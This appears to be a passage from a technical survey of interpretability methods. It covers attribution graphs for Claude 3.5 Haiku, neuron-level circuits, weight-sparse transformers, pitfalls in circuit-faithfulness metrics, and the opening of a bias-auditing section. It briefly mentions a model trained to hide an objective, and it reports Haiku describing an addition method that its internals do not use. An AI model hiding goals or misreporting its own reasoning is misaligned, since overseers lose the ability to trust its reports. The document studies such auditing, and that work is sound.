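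Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the equations are:

a₃ = JumpReLU(W₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, a₃ lists the activations of the features that read it, and ŷ₃ is the estimate of the MLP's output. D₁₃ holds the vectors that layer-1 features add at layer 3. Training is much like that of a sparse autoencoder, with the errors summed over all layers.

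Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can replace the series of single-layer features that represent it. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may misdescribe the model. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, and if the model does this, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

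The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features left out a substantial part of what the MLPs did.

### Making the replacement match on one prompt

Researchers can run a model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. In an 18-layer research model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest tokens. The test was also hard because errors in early layers disturb the inputs to later ones.

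A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time would be a poor guide to it. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model:

1. Add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
2. Fix every attention pattern at its value from the original run.
3. Fix the divisors that rescale the residual stream, for the same reason.

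The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

### Working out one connection

The value of each connection in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If the source has an activation of 2.0 and the strength is 0.3, it contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the target's input.

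Suppose the target's total input is 1.0 and the source supplies 0.6 of it. The remaining 0.4 might consist of 0.5 from a second feature, −0.2 from a feature that inhibits the target, and 0.1 from an error term. If the target is active only when its input exceeds 0.5, removing the source would leave an input of 0.4 and switch the target off completely, even though the source supplied only 60% of the total.

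The strength of 0.3 is the sum of the contributions from every route between the two features. The residual stream might contribute 0.1 directly, and an attention head the other 0.2. The head would pass on 0.4 if it gave all of its attention to the source feature's position, but it gives only half, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The graph includes that 0.2 but does not show why the head attended to that position.

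### From a full graph to a tested explanation

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program scores each node (a feature, token or error term) by its influence on the output. It multiplies the shares of input along each path from the node to the output, then adds the results for all the paths. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, which supplies half of the input to the output, that path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the first feature's score. The program ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. It keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence.

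Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the connections. This often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related nodes into "supernodes". For example, one prompt asks for the acronym of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group. Three of the active features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the three form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

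To test the resulting explanation, researchers change a group's activations in the original model, often to a negative multiple of their normal values. They then check whether later groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Some of the agreement is automatic because the experiment holds attention fixed and sets the MLP outputs directly up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features up to that layer have to match the graph. Effects in later layers, especially on the answer, are better evidence. The researchers usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the explanations look somewhat stronger than they would with a layer chosen in advance.

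### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both methods.

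Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step by suppressing the Dallas features. The Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step because the graph predicts this specific wrong answer.

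#### Rhymes chosen in advance

Haiku also wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and ended its line with "rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The features also influenced earlier words, including "like", which led up to the comparison with a rabbit. Changing the planned word had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" there in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may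 lack features for some of the words.

#### Two routes through an addition

For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the two results together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the features for numbers ending in 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98, with the wrong last digit but a mostly intact estimate. We would expect a last digit of 8 from adding 9 and 9. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from adding 6 and 6. The experiment therefore supports separate routes for the estimate and the last digit, but it doesn't show exactly how the model produces each digit.

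The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In an academic citation, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995 from the volume number 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying a 1, but the graph showed no such procedure.

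#### A default refusal for unknown names

Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it responds that it can't find a record of such a sports figure. The graphs suggest that features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with a user, and that features for familiar people and known answers suppress them.

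Activating the known-answer features made the model invent a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and many of the changes that worked had to be very large, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

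Attribution graphs suggest how some false answers arise. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them eventually led to a refusal.

### How much of the model the graphs leave out

These examples were chosen because they succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small fraction of what the model did. An experienced researcher could sometimes see a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, though tests could take longer.

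Attention causes many of the failures. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that features for the earlier "Sally" promote the same word again, not the matching step that induction heads perform. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might be a step back from older research in this respect.

The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features marking the text after that option, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that later work by Kamath and colleagues made progress on explaining attention through interactions between queries and keys, but that the resulting circuits are rarely simple because the computation is spread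 over many heads.

Error terms can also hide the cause of a model's behaviour. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software. The request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual text like this, where an auditor might most want to use it.

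A graph also leaves out inactive features unless someone asks for them. On the Jordan question, the important fact was that the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this only by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The replacement model matched the original model reasonably well one layer after a change, but much less well after several layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

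An explanation for one prompt may not carry over to another. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promoted the word in particular contexts.

The transcoder's weights should in principle describe how features interact on every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Those weights probably don't affect the model's behaviour. When the team looked only at features active on two-digit additions, most connections made sense. This worked partly because the team could test all 10,000 additions, which is impossible for most topics.

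### Which costs grow

The method has one large cost at the start and others that recur with every explanation:

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Training a transcoder | more layers, wider layers, more features and more training text |
| Computing a graph | a larger model and a longer prompt |
| Reading and testing a graph | more active features, and every further prompt or output token |

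Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features, trained on three times as much text. The larger model has about 4.5 times as many weights, but its transcoder would need about 18 times as much computing.

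Cross-layer transcoders grow quickly with model depth because each feature needs a separate output vector for each layer it can affect. With one feature per layer, an 18-layer model needs 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 vectors, while a 36-layer model needs 666. Cross-layer transcoders still perform at least as well as separate transcoders for each layer, given the same training compute, because they need fewer features. But each model needs its own transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 10 million features just to study a model that other researchers had trained to hide an objective.

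A program computes an attribution graph by running a backward pass for each active feature, using the same kind of gradient calculation as in training. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 23,500 active features and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. Each pass also takes more work on a longer prompt, so total computation grows faster than prompt length. The program can save time by starting at the output and following only the most influential features, but it may miss some of the others.

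Human time is harder to reduce. Each graph explains a single output token, so a 300-token reply would need 300 graphs. At an hour and a half per graph, reading them would take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to test the explanations. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, around 75 of the graphs would be informative. Researchers would not need to trace every token, but they would need some idea of where the problem is to choose the right ones.

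Outside researchers can avoid part of the engineering work because Anthropic has released a simplified version of the program it uses to explore graphs, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. They still need access to the weights of the model they want to study.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

Using the neurons a model already has avoids the need to train a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because they used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when the neurons' activations were used instead.

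The team also changed how it calculates each neuron's contribution. Like Ameisen and colleagues, it fixes the attention patterns and treats other nonlinear steps as constants. Many neurons multiply two numbers, and multiplying each number by its gradient counts the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but each number is given a contribution of 6, for a total of 12. The team's method therefore halves each contribution. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same experiments.

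Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by asking it to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept about 200 neurons and replaced the activations of the others with averages. The model retained almost all of its preference for the correct verb, measured by the logit difference. Removing those 200 neurons instead eliminated almost all of that preference. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same accuracy.

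The researchers then traced the question about Dallas in the version of Llama trained for conversation. A program found 257 important neurons, of which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups much like the ones in Haiku, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

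The similarity between the circuits is encouraging because they came from two models and two kinds of component, but the researchers already knew the Haiku result when they selected the 23 neurons. Because the neurons are part of the model, there are no reconstruction errors. But the method still holds the attention patterns fixed, and the dispute over whether neurons have clear meanings affects how far anyone can trust their labels. Neuron tracing removes the need to train a transcoder but leaves most of the human work. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

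### Labelling and grouping by program

The same team tried to automate that work in *ADAG* (2026). Its program describes each group of neurons by which parts of the prompt activate it and how it affects the output. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then turns the best descriptions into a short summary. The team tested the program on questions about state capitals and harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the analyses on Qwen3 32B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for this job.

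Arora and colleagues say *ADAG* largely solves the problems of grouping and description. If so, the number of prompts researchers can study would depend mainly on computing time. But a fluent summary can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, though people make mistakes too. Working only from examples of text, the Anthropic team thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. It corrected this because it could test the feature on every two-digit addition. An automatic labeller has no such complete set of examples for a concept like deception. Labelling also can't recover anything the graph leaves out, such as the reasons for an attention pattern.

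### Training models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the tracing method. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when they replaced the rest of the model with averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

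The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts. Unlike the graphs of Haiku, this circuit explains where the head attends as well as what it copies.

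Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, so a higher average means deeper nesting. But the average also falls as the number of tokens grows, which suggests that the model will misjudge long nested lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. As predicted, the model often failed to close long nested lists correctly, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

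The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained in detail, and had chosen those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models are interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models. If these explanations hold for all inputs, researchers wouldn't have to repeat the analysis for every prompt.

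Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

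They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the signal for a single one, and a bridge carried the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon.

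Both tests used a small, ordinary four-layer model. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything the model does, but someone would have to choose the behaviours in advance.

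## Testing whether a circuit explains the model

Researchers usually publish a circuit with a score for how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit for picking the right name kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. A high score does not prove that the circuit explains the model's behaviour, because the score depends on how researchers calculate it and a wrong or incomplete circuit can score well.

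### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches what the full model does. To measure it, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and compare the result with the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. F is 1 if the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated one. F can exceed 1 because components outside the circuit may lower the score of the right answer in the full model.

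A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce "Mary", and the circuit contains only A. A is sufficient, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove A from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still produces "Mary" using B. If the circuit were complete, removing any group of its components would affect the circuit and the model in the same way.

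A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. This requirement matters because the whole network is trivially faithful and complete, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. Removing one component at a time isn't enough to test minimality, because two components can each compensate for the loss of the other. A component should therefore count as necessary if removing it affects the circuit's performance after some of the others have been removed.

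### The score depends on the ablation

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0. With mean ablation, the model with everything ablated scores 1.0 and the circuit scores 3.4. With zero ablation, the same circuit scores 1.5 and the fully ablated model −1.0:

| Ablation | m(M) | m(∅) | m(C) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8 |
| Zero | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.5 |

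The model and the circuit are the same in both rows, and only the values that replace everything outside the circuit differ. The score also depends on the formula. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting m(∅), which would give 85% in the first row and 37.5% in the second.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. They then retested the name-picking circuit with several methods. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from other prompts rather than with averages, and when they ablated at every token rather than only at the positions outside the circuit. Scores were higher when they ablated individual connections rather than whole heads. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which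 ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

These differences arise partly because the type of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Every sentence in the name-picking task should be completed with a name. Mean ablation preserves this shared information, so the circuit only has to select the right name, whereas zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next.

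Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers whose weights came from a program instead of training, so the true algorithm was known. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, but substituting a value from another input leaves it intact, so the connection is necessary only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had counted it as part of the correct circuit, but their search methods used values from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tested found it perfectly.

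The choice of ablation can also mislead researchers about what components contribute. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about a particular capital.

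### Averages that hide wrong answers

Even with a fixed ablation, a circuit can match the model's average perfectly while being wrong on every prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Both averages are 2, so F is 1. But on the first prompt the circuit favours one answer much less strongly than the model does, and on the second it favours one answer where the model gives both the same logit.

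Miller and colleagues found that scores for the name-picking circuit varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging creates a new problem, because the percentage becomes extremely large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent.

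An average is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of these prompts, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits on those errors separately. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit matched it only 15.2% of the time and, since there were only two names to choose from, gave the right name the other 84.8%. Because errors are rare, the circuit still matched the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

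Circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors, even though the methods were designed to match its full output, including mistakes. We would expect circuits to reproduce errors somewhat less often than correct answers, because many errors are close calls that a small change can reverse. When the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice tests but remained for every name-picking circuit. One circuit for completing Python documentation didn't have this gap, matching 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

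The team then looked for what the name-picking circuit lacked. They added 63 combinations of attention head and position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of the model's errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the improvement didn't come from size alone.

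Some of the added heads passed on information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information with that for a different object, such as a snack instead of a bone, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object therefore influences which name the model picks. The original account, in which the model simply rules out the repeated name, omits this influence. Despite its high score, the original circuit would have taught little to someone trying to find out why the model makes mistakes.

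### Choosing between two circuits

Automatic methods use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, and researchers use it to choose among the resulting circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size.

Researchers ran four automatic circuit-finding methods 30 times each on four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in language models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its output and the model's. On 100 new prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, for one task, a valid answer). In both tests, they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts. When they compared pairs of circuits from the same method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse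 on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Some of these disagreements may be harmless. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The KL divergence is less than 0.001 for the first circuit and about 0.49 for the second, so the first is much more faithful by this measure. Only the second circuit has the same top answer as the model, but the first is arguably the better account of the model because it also gives the two names nearly equal probabilities.

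The differences were also small. When the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts, its score on them was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, one percentage point is three answers in 300, so chance could explain some of the reversals.

Zero ablation produced much larger failures. Geng and colleagues took a published circuit for naming a later year and swapped connections in it to make alternatives. When they measured faithfulness with zero ablation, the worse of two alternatives scored as more faithful in 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuits were on average about 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

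They attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces these with signals that may not fit the prompt. A circuit can then score well because the replacements disrupt it less. They tested this on 100 reversals that also appeared on new prompts. In 96 of them, restoring some of the original signals gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score.

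This is good evidence that ablation can cause reversals, though the researchers tried up to 50 combinations of signals in each case. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit couldn't compute itself. Their test of better behaviour also relied on ablation, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Nearly the same team did the study of model errors, so it would help if other researchers repeated both studies.

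### Self-repair and dormant pathways

Researchers often remove a component to show that the model depends on it, but other components may compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is missing, another can compensate even in language models trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of the backup heads. It also describes late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's most likely token. If these layers lower it less after a component is removed, they can hide some of the damage even though nothing has taken over that component's job.

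*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in the model Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the components after them restored part of the lost effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Later components have made up the other 1.5, so the drop is only a quarter of the head's normal contribution. Researchers can detect this by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it.

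An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y. The entry x is 1 on the "Mary" prompt and −1 on the "John" prompt, but no later component uses it. The entry y is 0 on both prompts, but later components add 2y to the logit for "Mary".

A researcher might guess that the direction (1, 1) carries the name, and patch only that direction from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt. This moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so y becomes 1 and the logit for "Mary" rises by 2. On the original prompts, neither entry affects which name the model gives, but the researcher could wrongly conclude from this experiment that the model uses the direction to pass on the name.

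*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that explanations based on them can misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that these explanations still let researchers predict and change the model's behaviour. Both points can be true, because a direction that changes the answer can be useful for controlling the model even if the model doesn't use it in normal operation.

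### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain more than one faithful circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They could also interpret each circuit as a series of logical operations in about 536 ways on average.

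These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit creates another perfect circuit. In a stricter test, the team took two different algorithms for the task and looked for places in the network that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They then changed the activations there and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

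Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer, at least up to four tasks. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

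Yavuz found a milder version in language models. A Goodfire essay had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced a similar change in three smaller models by giving 12 neurons the activations they had on a question whose answer was "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B.

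Yavuz repeated the experiment on other two-step questions, such as one that links the Eiffel Tower to France and France to Paris. In some cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer:

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preference | Questions on which two separate groups could each do so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
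| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate groups of neurons were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Activations from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was simple disruption. The results undermine the claim that the answer depends on one particular group of neurons alone, but not the weaker claim that this group is enough to change it.

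The same uncertainty affects claims that two models share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The groups of connections in the circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance, but each circuit's ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more.

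Much of the higher overlap came from the way the program handled ties. If the same 50 heads are tied in both models and the program takes the first ten in numerical order, it will choose the same ten in each. If it chooses ten at random in each model, we would expect only two of the ten to match. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Other claims held up better. When they compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, the circuits ranked in much the same order by size whichever extraction method they used. They also removed components that appeared in the circuits for proofs with several rules but not in those for single rules. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on the longer proofs but largely preserved it on the simpler ones.

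### Benchmarks, known circuits and certificates

Researchers can compare methods fairly if they agree on the prompts, the replacement values and the formula. MIB supplies these for four tasks, including picking names and answering science questions. It also has a private test set, which for the name-picking task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

Instead of judging a method by one circuit, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then calculate two scores:

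CPR = the average of F over all sizes

CMD = the average of |1 − F| over all sizes

If F is 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, which could look like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5, where 0 is best. CPR rewards methods that find components that help the model do the task. CMD rewards methods whose circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, including the effects of any parts that make it perform worse.

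On this benchmark, the best methods for finding circuits used gradients to estimate each connection's effect or learned which connections to keep. In a separate test of locating particular concepts, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers who competed on the benchmark found better circuits by combining methods and leaving out components whose contributions were unstable.

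Models with known circuits allow a more direct test. InterpBench provides small transformers trained to use a circuit chosen in advance, so researchers can check a method's results against that circuit. But success on these models may not carry over to ordinary ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with automatic methods, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the ordinary models. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

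Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address another weakness, which is that changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. Their method works with any program that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and find a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, and reject it if it is absent from more than τ of them.
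4. Make no decision about the others, and leave them out of the final circuit.

The team proves that, with high confidence, the decisions to keep or reject a component would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, this is log(0.6) / log(0.9) = 4.85, so the guarantee covers four changes. With a higher p, the guarantee covers more changes, but each run uses fewer examples. With 100 photographs and p = 0.9, each run uses about ten.

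Anani and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of image network and on GPT-2 small. In the best cases, the certified circuits were 56% more accurate or had 80% fewer components than ordinary ones. A circuit for crocodiles, for example, lost a component that responded to birds.

The guarantee covers a circuit's stability but not its correctness. If every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a water detector would appear in nearly every run and be certified. New photographs of crocodiles on land would reveal the mistake. Stability also doesn't rule out other circuits, because a program can consistently find the same circuit even when several exist.

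### What to ask of a published circuit

A reader who wants to know how far to trust a circuit should look for these checks:

1. **The full calculation.** The researchers should state the formula, the ablation, the score of the fully ablated model and the circuit's size, and give results for at least one other reasonable ablation. If the circuit consists of connections, they should ablate connections and not whole components.
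2. **Individual prompts.** They should show how much the score varies between prompts, and report separately how often the circuit matches the model's correct answers and its particular mistakes.
3. **New prompts.** The test should use prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, with different wording as well as different names or numbers.
4. **Suitable comparisons.** The circuit should do much better than random circuits of the same size. The researchers should also replace its activations with values from similar prompts, since components that merely supply a constant signal can pass a comparison with random ones.
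5. **Repeated searches.** They should run the search again with different examples, random seeds and ways of breaking ties, and report which components reappear.
6. **Removal from the full model.** They should remove the circuit, measure the damage and look for other components that compensate. If the model still does the task, the circuit isn't the only way it can do it.
7. **A risky prediction.** The explanation should predict something that would be surprising without it, such as a specific mistake on an unusual input, and the researchers should test this on the unaltered model, where no ablation can distort the result.

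## Auditing for bias and unfair treatment

An auditor checking a model for unfairness may want to know whether it uses a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination, and whether its decisions treat groups unequally. Feature visualisation and circuit analysis mostly help with the first question, because they examine how a model reaches a decision. The auditor needs the decisions themselves to measure unequal treatment.

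The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the model selects. Suppose a firm's model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and selects 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, and their ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

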